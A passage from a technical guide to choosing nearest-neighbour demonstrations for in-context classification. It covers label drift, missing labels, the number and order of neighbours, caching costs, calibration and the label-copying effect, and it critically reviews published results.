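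At n = 16, retrieval was ahead until about 0.4 of the inputs had reversed labels, but at n = 512 it had already fallen behind at 0.1. At a drift of 0.4, using 32 times as many neighbours lowered the excess error by only 0.4 points. Every 10% of drift raises the error by about 3 points rather than 10 because the labels are noisy, so choosing the worse label on an input makes the answer wrong about 65% of the time instead of 35%.

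Drift therefore matters most when the prompt contains many demonstrations. With only a few, random demonstrations are so uninformative that even neighbours from a badly mismatched pool can work better.

### Pools with many annotators

Posterior drift arises naturally when several people label the data and disagree. Zhu and colleagues used sentences rated by four or five people each, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The raters disagreed about 40% of the time. The training set has 59,235 ratings by 1,481 annotators, with at most 40 from each. The task was to predict the ratings of 878 of these annotators on 1,419 test examples, so the right answer for a sentence depended on who had rated it.

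Zhu and colleagues retrieved neighbours from four pools with increasing drift: the annotator's own ratings, those plus the ratings of 100 other people, everyone's ratings, and everyone's except the annotator's own. The baseline drew random demonstrations from the annotator's own ratings. The table gives error rates for Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B.

| Source of the demonstrations | 4B, n = 4 | 4B, n = 16 | 4B, n = 32 | 27B, n = 4 | 27B, n = 16 | 27B, n = 32 |
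|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own ratings, random | 53.8% | 34.8% | 11.7% | 51.4% | 34.1% | 13.2% |
| Own ratings, nearest | 26.3% | 9.8% | 7.2% | 11.8% | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| Own and 100 others', nearest | 26.5% | 16.2% | 14.2% | 16.5% | 15.5% | 16.3% |
| Everyone's, nearest | 53.5% | 49.1% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| Everyone else's, nearest | 63.3% | 61.5% | 61.9% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.2% |

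As the theory predicts, errors rise with drift. In the two pools with the most drift, they hardly fall as n grows. The 27B model more than halved the error at n = 4 when the pool held only the annotator's own ratings, but changed it by less than three points in the two worst pools. Neither model could tell whose rating it was reading, because each demonstration contained only a sentence and a label. Zhu and colleagues conclude that pooling all available data is not a safe default, and that a smaller pool that matches the queries can be better.

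The test sentences, however, seem to occur in the annotators' own training ratings as well. With random demonstrations, the 4B model's error was 53.8%, 48.1%, 34.8% and 11.7% at n = 4, 8, 16 and 32. Learning curves normally flatten, but this one falls in a nearly straight line, by about 1.5 points for each added example. Nearly every annotator has 40 training ratings, so if the test sentence is among them, n random draws include it with probability n/40. If the model were wrong 60% of the time without the sentence and never with it, the error would be 54%, 48%, 36% and 12%, close to the observed values.

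The last two rows of the table fit the same explanation. The pools of everyone's ratings and everyone else's ratings differ by at most 40 of 59,235 items, less than 0.1%, yet their errors differ by about 10 to 14 points. So few items could matter that much only if they were regularly among the closest to the query, as copies of the same sentence would be. Zhu and colleagues do not mention checking for such overlap.

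If this explanation is right, the low errors in the first three rows come largely from finding the annotator's own rating of the same sentence, and the experiment exaggerates how well a small matching pool would work on new sentences. The 62% error with other people's ratings would also be about the same as the error with the annotator's own ratings of different sentences. The experiment would still show that adding more ratings from other people does not help, but it would be weak evidence that those ratings are worse than a few random ones from the annotator. The simulations are better evidence of how much drift raises the error, though they involve no language model.

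### Pools that lack some labels

A pool can also lack examples of some labels. This happens when a user adds a new label before anyone has collected examples of it, when a label is very rare, or when annotators covered only part of the label list. Zhu and colleagues' bound does not apply then, because it requires the pool to cover every kind of input that appears among the queries.

A neighbour vote can only return labels that are in the pool, so it gets a query wrong whenever the correct label is missing. A language model can still return the missing label if the instruction lists it, but all the neighbours will support other labels. Suppose the shop adds the label "damaged", which no message in the pool has yet, and a customer writes, "The vase arrived in pieces." With no demonstrations, the model gives "damaged" 80%, "delivery" 15% and "refund" 5%. The three nearest messages are all labelled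 "delivery". In the weighted-vote formula, "damaged" starts with a lead of log(0.8 / 0.15) = 1.67 over "delivery", and the unanimous vote adds g to the score for "delivery". If g is 4, the model answers "delivery" with a probability of 91%.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete In-Context Learning*, measured the effect of removing classes from the pool on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using InternVL 2.5-8B, a model that accepts images. Accuracy was 86.7% with no demonstrations and 93.7% with a complete pool. Removing a single class from the pool lowered it to 88.5%. They give the same figure for a pool with only one class left, which is hard to reconcile with the gradual decline they describe. Each class makes up a tenth of the photographs, so if the whole loss fell on the missing class, accuracy on that class would have dropped by about 52 percentage points,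 but Wang and colleagues do not report it separately.

Their remedy, Iterative Judgments and Integrated Prediction (IJIP), replaces one question with many answers by a yes-or-no question for each label.

1. Retrieve the nearest examples as usual.
2. Rewrite each example's label as a list of answers. A photograph of a dog becomes "dog, not cat, not fish".
3. Ask the model all the yes-or-no questions about the query in a single prompt.
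4. If exactly one answer is yes, return that label. If several are, ask the model to choose among those. If none is, ask the ordinary question with all the labels.

The model therefore runs at most twice per query. With many labels, the prompt becomes long, so a second version groups similar labels and trains a small network to choose the number of groups.

Wang and colleagues argue that every example now carries information about the missing label, since each photograph of a dog or a cat is also an example of "not fish". But these examples are all negative, so a vote over them would still reject "fish" every time. The gain probably comes from asking about each label separately and from the second look at the query, which should help with complete pools too.

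Their results mostly support this reading. The table compares KATE with the version of IJIP that needs no training, with results for each task averaged over three models. SNLI is a test with the same three labels as MNLI.

| Task | Pool | KATE | IJIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | one label left | 37.4% | 50.7% |
| SST-5 | one label missing | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| SST-5 | complete | 45.8% | 50.5% |
| SNLI | one label left | 66.9% | 70.6% |
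| SNLI | one label missing | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| SNLI | complete | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | one label left | 86.5% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | one label missing | 92.4% | 94.9% |

IJIP beat KATE in every row, and by 4 to 5 points even with complete pools. On SST-5 its gain over KATE was more than twice as large when labels were missing, so it does seem to help more in that case. But on SNLI both methods did better with a label missing than with a complete pool, IJIP by nine points, which is odd if the test inputs were the same. Either the conditions differed, or the neighbours with the third label were misleading the models, which is possible because a neighbour's label carries so little information on this task.

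IJIP also depends on how well the model recognises classes without labelled examples. As the share of missing classes rose from 10% to 90%, its accuracy with the 4-billion-weight InternVL model fell only from 92.1% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10, but from 77.4% to 47.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of ten classes of clothing. Yes-or-no questions can keep the neighbours' labels from overriding what the model learned in training, but a model that cannot recognise a class on its own still needs labelled examples of it.

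## How many neighbours to show, and in what order

In the shop example, the neighbour vote gave the right label at k = 3 and the wrong one at k = 1, 2 and 4. Language models are usually less sensitive to a change of one in k, but the best k still ranges from one to several hundred, depending on the task, the model and how the examples are chosen.

Raising k reduces the influence of any one wrong label. If a task has two labels and each neighbour independently has the right one with probability 0.8, a majority vote is right 80% of the time with one neighbour, 90% with three, 94% with five and 98% with nine. A larger k also shows the model more of the label set. If 77 labels are equally common in the pool, 77 random demonstrations include the query's correct label only 63% of the time, while 385 include it 99% of the time.

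Showing more neighbours has drawbacks too. Additional neighbours are less similar to the query, so the figure of 0.8 falls as k rises. Models also use very long prompts less reliably, and every extra token costs money.

### From one demonstration to two thousand

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared random demonstrations with the pool items that BM25 ranked highest for each query, and later studies build on this comparison. The tests covered five classification datasets and models with about 7 billion weights, including a version of Llama 2 that accepts 80,000 tokens. Scores for random demonstrations are averages over ten draws. All scores come from 250 test queries per dataset, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about two points.

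Raising the number of random demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 improved the 80,000-token model's accuracy by 36.8 points on average. The table gives the model's best accuracy under each method and the number of random demonstrations at which it reached 95% of its best score. TREC-fine divides the TREC question types into 50 finer ones. The last three datasets contain short requests, each labelled with what the user wants.

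| Dataset | Labels | Random | BM25 | Random demonstrations for 95% of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 90.0% | 94.3% | 75 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 77.2% | 83.9% | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 87.5% | 89.6% | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 88.1% | 94.0% | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 89.3% | 93.8% | 1,000 |

Tasks with more labels needed more demonstrations. To test whether the number of labels was the reason, Bertsch and colleagues removed a random half of them. The point of 95% fell from 50% of the context window (the longest prompt the model accepts) to 23% on Clinic-150, and from 43% to 29% on Banking-77. It hardly changed on NLU, so the number of labels is only part of the explanation.

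Retrieval's lead over random choice shrank as prompts grew. On Banking-77, where retrieval helped most, the lead fell from 51.5 points with one demonstration to 4.9 points with 1,500. The lead with one demonstration was so large partly because the prompts had no instruction listing the labels, so a single random example gave the model only one of the 77 label names, usually the wrong one. The lead with 1,500 may be small partly because some of the "retrieved" examples were random too. When fewer than k pool items shared an uncommon word with the query, Bertsch and colleagues filled the remaining places at random.

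A small retrieved set can beat a very large random one. On Banking-77, the original Llama 2 reached 92.4% with 100 retrieved examples, about as many as fit in its context window. The long-context version reached 88.0% with 1,750 random examples.

The long prompts seem to work because the model finds the relevant examples in them, much as a retriever would. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by restricting attention among 500 Banking-77 demonstrations. Each block of 50 could attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block, while the query could attend to everything. Accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 77.5%, so the examples gain little from attending to distant examples, and most of the benefit comes from the query attending to them.

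Bertsch and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further on labelled examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 both fully and with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. With few examples, in-context learning generally beat LoRA. On most datasets LoRA never caught up with long prompts even when it had more data, but full fine-tuning on far more examples than a prompt can hold gave the highest accuracy. The exception was Clinic-150, where neither kind of fine-tuning beat in-context learning at an equal number of examples. These results somewhat overstate fine-tuning's accuracy, because the researchers chose the stage of training with the best test score. However, a fine-tuned model needs no demonstrations when it answers, so training on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 if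 there are many queries.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, tested on Clinic-150 with 50 to 3,000 demonstrations, improved at first but levelled off sooner than smaller models. Some of their gain came from giving fewer answers that were not valid labels. An instruction listing the labels could achieve that part of the gain with a much shorter prompt.

### Later evidence on long prompts

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, found even less benefit from choosing examples carefully. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets of translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification, with 64 demonstrations in the main comparison. Choosing the examples most similar to the query was statistically significantly better than random choice in only 5 of 54 cases. Chance alone would produce up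 to about three such results at their 5% threshold.

That result is weaker evidence for labelling, because only five of the datasets are classification tasks, and 3 of the 5 significant cases fall among the 15 tests on them. A non-significant test does not show that two methods are equal. Still, on Banking-77, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88.6% with the best of several selection methods and 87.8% with random choice, a much smaller gap than Bertsch and colleagues found with weaker models. Baek and colleagues also found that similar examples did particularly well when there were few examples.

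They also observed that performance usually began to fall once the examples took up more than a quarter of the context window. They repeated examples to fill the largest prompts, so this figure comes from long prompts containing duplicates. The limit rarely matters for short texts. A quarter of Gemini 1.5 Pro's two-million-token window would hold about 18,000 Banking-77 examples, more than the whole training set.

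*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that too many neighbours can do harm. The researchers gave Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights up to 5,390 demonstrations from Banking-77, enough to fill the 128,000-token window. The table uses the exact scores from their company's post, *Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

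| Demonstrations | 8B, random | 8B, nearest | 70B, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 43% | 57% |
| 77 | 68.0% | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 154 | 73.3% | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| 308 | 76.6% | 85.6% | 82.4% |
| 385 | 78.2% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
| 3,850 | 80.8% | 67.8% | 88.6% |
| 5,390 | 82.3% | 53.4% | 80.3% |

The 8B model with 77 neighbours did better than the 70B model with any number of random demonstrations. Since 77 was the smallest number of neighbours that Upasani and colleagues tried, the best number may be lower.

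They report that accuracy with random demonstrations levels off at 50 to 70 examples per class. They tested nothing between 5 per class (385 in total) and 50 per class (3,850), so they cannot locate the point that precisely. Accuracy rose by 10 points between 1 and 5 per class and by only 4 more up to 70. The 70B model scored best with 3,850 demonstrations, which took up about 70% of its window, so a limit of a quarter of the window does not hold in general.

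Redundancy, where near copies crowd out variety, is Upasani and colleagues' explanation for the decline with neighbours, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Banking-77 has about 10,000 training questions, so the nearest 5,390 are the nearer half of the pool. A random half contains fewer of the useful examples but scored 29 points higher. The arrangement of the prompt is a more likely cause. If the examples were sorted by similarity, questions with the same label would have been grouped together, and if the most similar came first, the best examples would have been more than 100,000 tokens from the query. Upasani and colleagues do not give the order they used. Bertsch and colleagues saw no such collapse on the same dataset, where retrieved demonstrations scored 94.0% at best and 93.0% at the largest size.

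More demonstrations help some tasks much more than others. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 70B model's accuracy rose from 38.8% with no demonstrations to 93.7% with 4, and did not improve further with 32. Such a large gain from so few examples probably means that they taught the model the expected form of the answer. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that GPT-4o-mini labelled film reviews as accurately with 1 neighbour as with 30.

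### Tasks with many labels

With dozens of labels and a short context window, a prompt cannot show even one example of each label. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) used retrieval to choose which labels the model sees. From a pool with 5 or 10 examples per label, a sentence encoder retrieved the 20 nearest to each query, so a prompt showed at most 20 different labels. The language model wrote its answer freely, and the same encoder then matched that answer to the closest label name.

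The table gives accuracy with 10 examples per label in the pool. HWU64 consists of requests with 64 labels. DeBERTa, a smaller model, was trained on the pool.

| Method | Banking-77 | HWU64 | Clinic-150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the nearest example | 85.4% | 75.5% | 84.8% |
| Trained DeBERTa | 88.4% | 86.9% | 95.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, 20 neighbours | 89.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, 20 neighbours | 90.6% | 89.8% | 97.1% |
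| Llama 2 70B, prompt filled to 4,000 tokens | 92.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

Giving the model only a partial view did little harm on these datasets. Llama 2 7B, with no training on the task, matched or slightly beat a trained classifier. Filling the prompt with examples helped the 70B model on all three datasets. The 7B model gained 2.5 points on HWU64, less than a point on Clinic-150 and nothing on Banking-77. In other tests, small models lost accuracy as prompts grew.

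The neighbours narrow the choice of labels, and the particular examples shown also matter. Milios and colleagues kept the labels the retriever found for each query but replaced the examples with others that had the same labels. Accuracy on HWU64 fell for both LLaMA 7B and OPT 175B, an open model about the size of GPT-3.

The method struggles when the right label seldom appears among the neighbours. GoEmotions is a set of online comments labelled with emotions, and its largest class is "neutral". Of the 1,605 neutral comments in the test set, only 9% had "neutral" among the three most common labels the retriever found, and 18% had it among the top five. A neutral comment about a football match has neighbours about football, and most of those express some emotion. Removing every neutral example from the pool left the score unchanged, at about 29 out of 100.

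One can check for this problem before running any language model by counting, for each k, how often the correct label of a labelled input appears among its k nearest neighbours. If that share is still rising at k = 20, a larger k may help, and if it is low even at 100, the encoder is a bad fit for the task.

### What the demonstrations cost

A large set of demonstrations is affordable only if the provider does not have to process it again for each query. With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's internal vectors for the beginning of the first prompt, and later requests that begin with exactly the same text reuse them at a lower price. This works for a fixed set of demonstrations but not for neighbours, which change with every query.

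Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for reading cached tokens, except on Claude Opus 5.5, where it charges 5%, and on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it charges 2.5%. Writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price if the cache lasts five minutes and twice the normal price if it lasts an hour.

A Banking-77 demonstration averages 27.4 tokens, so showing 20 neighbours per query for 1,000 queries takes 20 × 27.4 × 1,000 = 548,000 uncached tokens. A cached set of 1,500 demonstrations is 41,100 tokens long, so 1,000 queries require reading 41.1 million tokens from the cache. The table converts all token counts to millions of tokens at the normal price, including one five-minute cache write. It leaves out the query and the answer, which cost the same in every row.

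| Demonstrations per query | Cached reads at 0.1 | At 0.05 | At 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neighbours | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 100 neighbours | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| 20 neighbours and 180 cached | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 1,500 cached | 4.16 | 2.11 | 1.08 |

The cached set of 1,500 costs 7.6 times as much as 20 neighbours at the ordinary discount, and twice as much at the steepest one. In general, k fresh demonstrations cost about as much as k/f cached ones, where f is the cached price as a fraction of the fresh price. So 20 neighbours cost about as much as 200, 400 or 800 cached examples, depending on the discount. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has gpt-6-astra-law at $10 per million fresh tokens and $1 per million cached ones. At those prices, the 20 neighbours cost $5.48 and the cached set costs $41.10.

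All of this assumes that queries arrive close together. A service that gets one message every two hours would pay to write the cache each time, which costs more than sending the examples uncached.

On Banking-77, showing a few neighbours is cheaper and more accurate than showing a large random set, at least for the models that Bertsch and colleagues tested. A large cached set makes more sense where similarity does little to predict the label, or where a team does not want to run a retriever.

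Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, start the prompt with a cached block of random demonstrations, followed by the query's 20 nearest neighbours and then the query. In a variant, they cluster the test inputs and fill the cached block with the pool items nearest to the cluster centres, which requires knowing at least some of the queries in advance.

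They tested prompts of 50 to 200 demonstrations with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four datasets, including TREC-fine and ANLI. On TREC-fine, accuracy with neighbours alone barely changed beyond 50 demonstrations, while accuracy with random demonstrations was still rising at 200. Both hybrids matched neighbours alone on the datasets where neighbours did best, and beat them on ANLI and on MetaTool, which tests whether a model chooses the right software tool. On MetaTool, neighbours alone did no better than zero-shot prompting, random demonstrations did better, and the hybrid did better still.

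Golchin and colleagues report that the hybrid reduces computation by nearly two times with 50 demonstrations and ten times with 200. They count attention operations, which grow with the square of the number of fresh tokens. If we count demonstrations instead of tokens, 200 fresh ones need 200² = 40,000 operations. The hybrid, with 180 cached demonstrations and 20 fresh neighbours, needs 180 × 20 = 3,600 for the neighbours to attend to the cached block and 20² = 400 for them to attend to each other, a total of 4,000. Customers save less because providers charge by the token. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, 1,000 queries with 200 fresh demonstrations each cost as much as 5.48 million full-price tokens, and the hybrid costs as much as 1.05 million, about a fifth.

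Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, use a small language model to choose the fixed block instead of filling it at random. They train a short sequence of artificial token vectors that stands in for the demonstrations, and record the direction in which each labelled example pushes those vectors during training. Then they pick examples one at a time so that the chosen set's average push is close to that of the whole training set. Across nine datasets and prompts of 4 to 128 demonstrations, the chosen sets beat random ones by 4% on average on Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and by about 2% on five commercial models.

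### A different k for each query

A fixed k gives every query the same number of neighbours, although the neighbours' labels agree for some queries and conflict for others. Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis (2024), in *One size doesn't fit all*, train a small network to predict k for each query.

1. For each labelled training input, retrieve its 10 nearest neighbours.
2. Run the language model 11 times on that input, with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and record which values of k give the correct label. The result is a list of 11 yes-or-no entries.
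3. Train a network with one hidden layer to predict this list from the input's embedding and the labels of its 10 neighbours.
4. For a new query, use the k to which the network gives the highest probability of success.

The baseline is the best fixed k from 1 to 10, chosen on a held-out tenth of the training set. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the labels, with the fixed or average k in brackets.

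| Dataset | Llama 2 7B, fixed | Llama 2 7B, predicted | Phi-2, fixed | Phi-2, predicted | Llama 2 13B, fixed | Llama 2 13B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.8 (9) | 89.5 (8.2) | 92.5 (10) | 93.5 (5.6) | 88.1 (9) | 90.3 (4.9) |
| TREC | 66.1 (9) | 73.6 (9.6) | 61.9 (8) | 72.9 (5.6) | 70.7 (9) | 75.3 (4.9) |
| CoLA | 60.1 (10) | 66.2 (7.4) | 64.3 (9) | 66.1 (7.9) | 64.7 (8) | 67.1 (2.0) |
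| RTE | 59.7 (10) | 62.5 (8.3) | 72.4 (1) | 74.7 (1.2) | 62.1 (4) | 67.4 (3.7) |

Predicting k added 4.1 points on average, often with fewer demonstrations. The largest gain was 11 points, for Phi-2 on TREC.

The gain is probably smaller in practice. In 10 of the 12 cases the best fixed k was 8 or more, near the top of the permitted range, so a fixed k of 20 or 30 might have closed some of the gap. The models are also small and old and use extra examples badly, so they have more to gain from leaving them out. Preparation requires many runs of the language model. Chandra and colleagues trained the network on half of the training data, which for TREC's 5,500 questions means about 30,000 runs, although they found that 30% of the data was enough to beat the fixed k. Changing the language model means repeating the preparation, because which k works depends on the model.

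They also report that choosing k perfectly for each query would give F1 scores from 86 to 99. This ceiling is misleading when there are two labels, because a model that tossed a coin at each of the 11 values of k would give the right label at least once for all but 1 query in 2,048.

### Nearest first or nearest last

KATE put the most similar example first, but the order made little difference on Natural Questions. Milios and colleagues found that order had large effects on labelling with the next generation of models. The table gives accuracy with 20 neighbours.

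| Model | Banking-77, nearest first | Banking-77, nearest last | Clinic-150, nearest first | Clinic-150, nearest last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 73.6% | 85.7% | 81.1% | 89.2% |
| LLaMA 7B | 83.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| LLaMA 65B | 88.1% | 90.7% | 93.5% | 94.5% |

Putting the nearest example last worked better in every comparison tested, though the larger model was less sensitive to the order. The likely reason is recency bias, the tendency of language models to repeat the label of the last example. With the nearest example last, this bias favours the label most likely to be right. On Banking-77, the nearest example has the correct label 85% of the time. Ending with the least similar of the 20 examples biases the model towards a label that is probably wrong.

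The effect of order seems to have mostly gone in stronger models. The models that Baek and colleagues tested averaged 53.9 on classification with the nearest examples last, 53.4 with the nearest first and 53.9 in random order. Long prompts are also less sensitive to order. When Bertsch and colleagues reshuffled the same demonstrations, less than half as many answers changed with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. Placing the nearest example last takes no extra work and has done no harm in these tests, and in a hybrid prompt the neighbours have to come last anyway.

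Grouping the demonstrations by label can greatly reduce accuracy in long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues sorted Clinic-150 demonstrations by label. With few demonstrations this hardly mattered, because most labels occurred only once or not at all. With 1,169 demonstrations, it lowered the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points. This is easy to do by accident, since labelled data often comes in files sorted by label.

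### Balanced labels and calibration

A retriever may return ten examples with the same label, but two studies found that forcing a balance across labels hurt performance. Using the 8B model, Upasani and colleagues compared prompts that had the same number of examples for each of the 77 labels with prompts whose examples were chosen without regard to label.

| Demonstrations | Random | Random, balanced | Nearest | Nearest, balanced |
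|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 68.0% | 57.3% | 90.2% | 83.4% |
| 385 | 78.2% | 30.2% | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| 5,390 | 82.3% | 45.2% | 53.4% | 67.4% |

The difference between the two random columns is hard to explain by balance alone. A random draw of 385 examples already contains about five per label, so forcing exactly five should change little, yet accuracy fell by 48 points. If the balanced prompts listed the examples label by label, which is the natural way to build them, grouping would account for much of the drop. Balanced neighbours at k = 77 are a more meaningful comparison, because balancing them replaces most of the nearest examples with distant ones that have other labels, which could plausibly cause a loss of about seven points.

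The other study, *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026), classifies articles that mostly belong to the negative class. Prompts that always contained two negative examples and one positive one did worse than prompts with the plain nearest neighbours found by any of three encoders. These prompts also always put the negative examples first, so order may have contributed here too.

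Majority-label bias is the reason people want balance in the first place. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed that GPT-3 favours labels that are frequent in the prompt, whatever the query, as well as labels near its end. Their correction, contextual calibration, runs the model once on the same demonstrations with a meaningless query such as "N/A". The answer shows how far the prompt alone tilts the model. The corrected score of a label y, with C for the demonstrations and x for the query, is

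score(y) = p(y | C, x) / p(y | C, "N/A"),

and dividing by the sum over all labels turns the scores back into probabilities. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 points on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Calibration was designed for demonstrations that do not depend on the query, and with neighbours it can remove useful information. Suppose the shop's prompt contains B ("delivery"), D ("refund") and A ("refund"). The model gives "refund" 70% when the query is replaced by "N/A", and 60% for the message about the late parcel and the money. The corrected scores are 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for "refund" and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 for "delivery", so "refund" drops to 39% and the answer becomes "delivery", which is wrong. Correcting for the "refund" majority would be right if the demonstrations were random, because the majority would be due to chance, but a majority among neighbours is evidence about the query. Calibration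 therefore suits a fixed set of demonstrations, where it also needs only one extra run in total instead of one for every query.

### Choosing k on held-out data

The best number of neighbours, k, varies so much that the only reliable way to choose it is to test different values on labelled inputs that are not in the prompt.

1. Set aside several hundred labelled inputs that resemble the queries the system will receive. Keep half of them for the final score. Remove all of them from the pool, along with any other copies of the same texts, since a copy would make every k look better than it is.
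2. Without a language model, compute for each k how often the correct label appears among the neighbours and how often their vote is right.
3. Run the language model at k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, with the nearest example last and all the label names in the instruction. If the best score is at 64, go on to 128.
4. Compare the best k with each smaller one on the same inputs, and take the smallest k that is not clearly worse.
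5. Add a cached block of a few hundred shuffled random demonstrations in front of the neighbours, and keep it if the gain justifies the price.
6. Score the chosen prompt on the half that has played no part so far. Taking the best of eight or more settings picks out some luck along with the merit, so the score from step 3 will be slightly too high.

Step 4 needs some arithmetic because small differences between values of k are mostly noise. Suppose the model labels 440 of 500 inputs correctly at k = 8 and 448 at k = 16, with 20 inputs right only at k = 16 and 12 right only at k = 8. The difference of 8 has a standard error of about √(20 + 12) = 5.7, so it could easily be chance, and k = 8 needs half as many demonstrations. If instead 32 inputs were right only at k = 16 and 4 only at k = 8, the difference of 28 would be nearly five times its standard error of 6, and the extra eight neighbours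 would clearly help.

The number of neighbours has to be tuned again when the language model changes. On RTE, with the same pool and encoder, Chandra and colleagues searched for a fixed k and chose 10 for Llama 2 7B, 4 for Llama 2 13B and 1 for Phi-2.

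## When a near neighbour carries the wrong label

The best-known experiment on wrong labels found that they hardly matter, which is surprising if a model takes a vote over the labels in its prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the demonstrations' labels with ones drawn at random from the task's label set. They tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring the answers, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. With 16 demonstrations per prompt, scores fell by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average in classification.

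Min and colleagues then gave two models demonstrations in which every label was wrong, on classification and on multiple-choice questions. In three of these four cases, the prompts kept 92 to 100% of the improvement that demonstrations bring. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, the score dropped by nearly 10%. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels exist and how the prompt is laid out. Replacing the demonstrations' texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings, more than random labels did.

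The experiment's design limits how far this result generalizes. In a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time. Several models, including GPT-J with ordinary scoring, did no better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could hardly make them worse. Most importantly for this method, Min and colleagues chose the demonstrations at random, so most had little to do with the query.

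### The copying effect

Within the year, a group with several of the same members compared correct and random labels again in *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022), using GPT-J on three sets of customer reviews. With random demonstrations, the two kinds of label gave similar accuracy, as Min and colleagues had found. When the demonstrations were the query's nearest neighbours, random labels did much worse than correct ones.

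Lyu and colleagues use the term "copying effect" for a model's tendency to repeat the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the query. In one of their examples, the query is a review saying that a music player may be cool but is not worth the price, and a demonstration in the prompt reads "This player is not worth any price." The model answered "great" when that demonstration was labelled "great" and "terrible" when it was labelled "terrible".

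To measure it, they put an exact copy of the query among the demonstrations, with either the correct label or the wrong one. The table shows the share of answers that matched the copy's label on CR, a set of product reviews with two labels. GPT-NeoX has 20 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-J.

| Label on the copy | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

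With two labels, a model that repeats the wrong one gives the wrong answer. GPT-J was right 90.8% of the time when the copy's label was correct and 26.1% of the time when it was wrong, though the prompts differed by only one word. The larger model copied the label more often in both cases.

By these figures, GPT-J's accuracy is (90.8 − 64.7e)% if a share e of the copies have the wrong label. With 20% wrong labels, that is 77.9%. GPT-J scored 73.2% on the same reviews with no demonstrations, so the copy improves accuracy only if fewer than about 27% of the labels are wrong. This threshold is specific to GPT-J and this dataset. It would be lower for a model that copied labels as readily but had higher zero-shot accuracy.

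A second study, *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), supports the finding. It reports that giving random labels to similar examples in the prompt significantly lowered performance on almost all of the datasets tested.

### Two ways to weaken copying

Lyu and colleagues' method, Z-ICL, creates demonstrations without any labelled data. It finds sentences similar to the query in a large collection of ordinary text and gives each a random label. Because the labels are random, copying them hurts accuracy, and Lyu and colleagues propose two ways to reduce it.

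The first, called physical neighbour, replaces each retrieved sentence with the sentence next to it in the source document. That sentence usually comes from the same kind of text but resembles the query less. The second, synonym labelling, replaces the label words in the demonstrations with synonyms. If the possible answers are "great" and "terrible", the demonstrations use "good" and "bad", so the model cannot copy a label word exactly.

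The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy with 16 demonstrations. The six datasets in the first column come from sources that the text collection covers, such as Amazon and Yelp reviews. The three in the second column contain film reviews, which the collection does not cover.

| Demonstrations | Six covered datasets | Three film-review datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 51.3% |
| Random sentences, random labels | 60.7% | 62.9% |
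| Nearest sentences, random labels | 58.5% | 56.3% |
| Nearest sentences, random labels, both remedies | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| Random training examples, correct labels | 67.9% | 72.6% |

Without the remedies, the nearest sentences did worse than random ones. With both remedies, they came within 2.1 points of real labelled examples on the covered datasets, though not on the film reviews. But on a set of tweets, GPT-J with ordinary scoring fell from 39.5% with no demonstrations to 20.5% with Z-ICL.

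Each remedy helped on its own. Synonyms worked better than random English words, which worked better than the original labels, and the choice of label words mattered most when the sentences were the very nearest. Lyu and colleagues also switched off the attention heads most responsible for copying, which raised accuracy in every version of the method. The gain was largest with the nearest sentences and smallest with physical neighbours, as expected if the remedies work by reducing copying.

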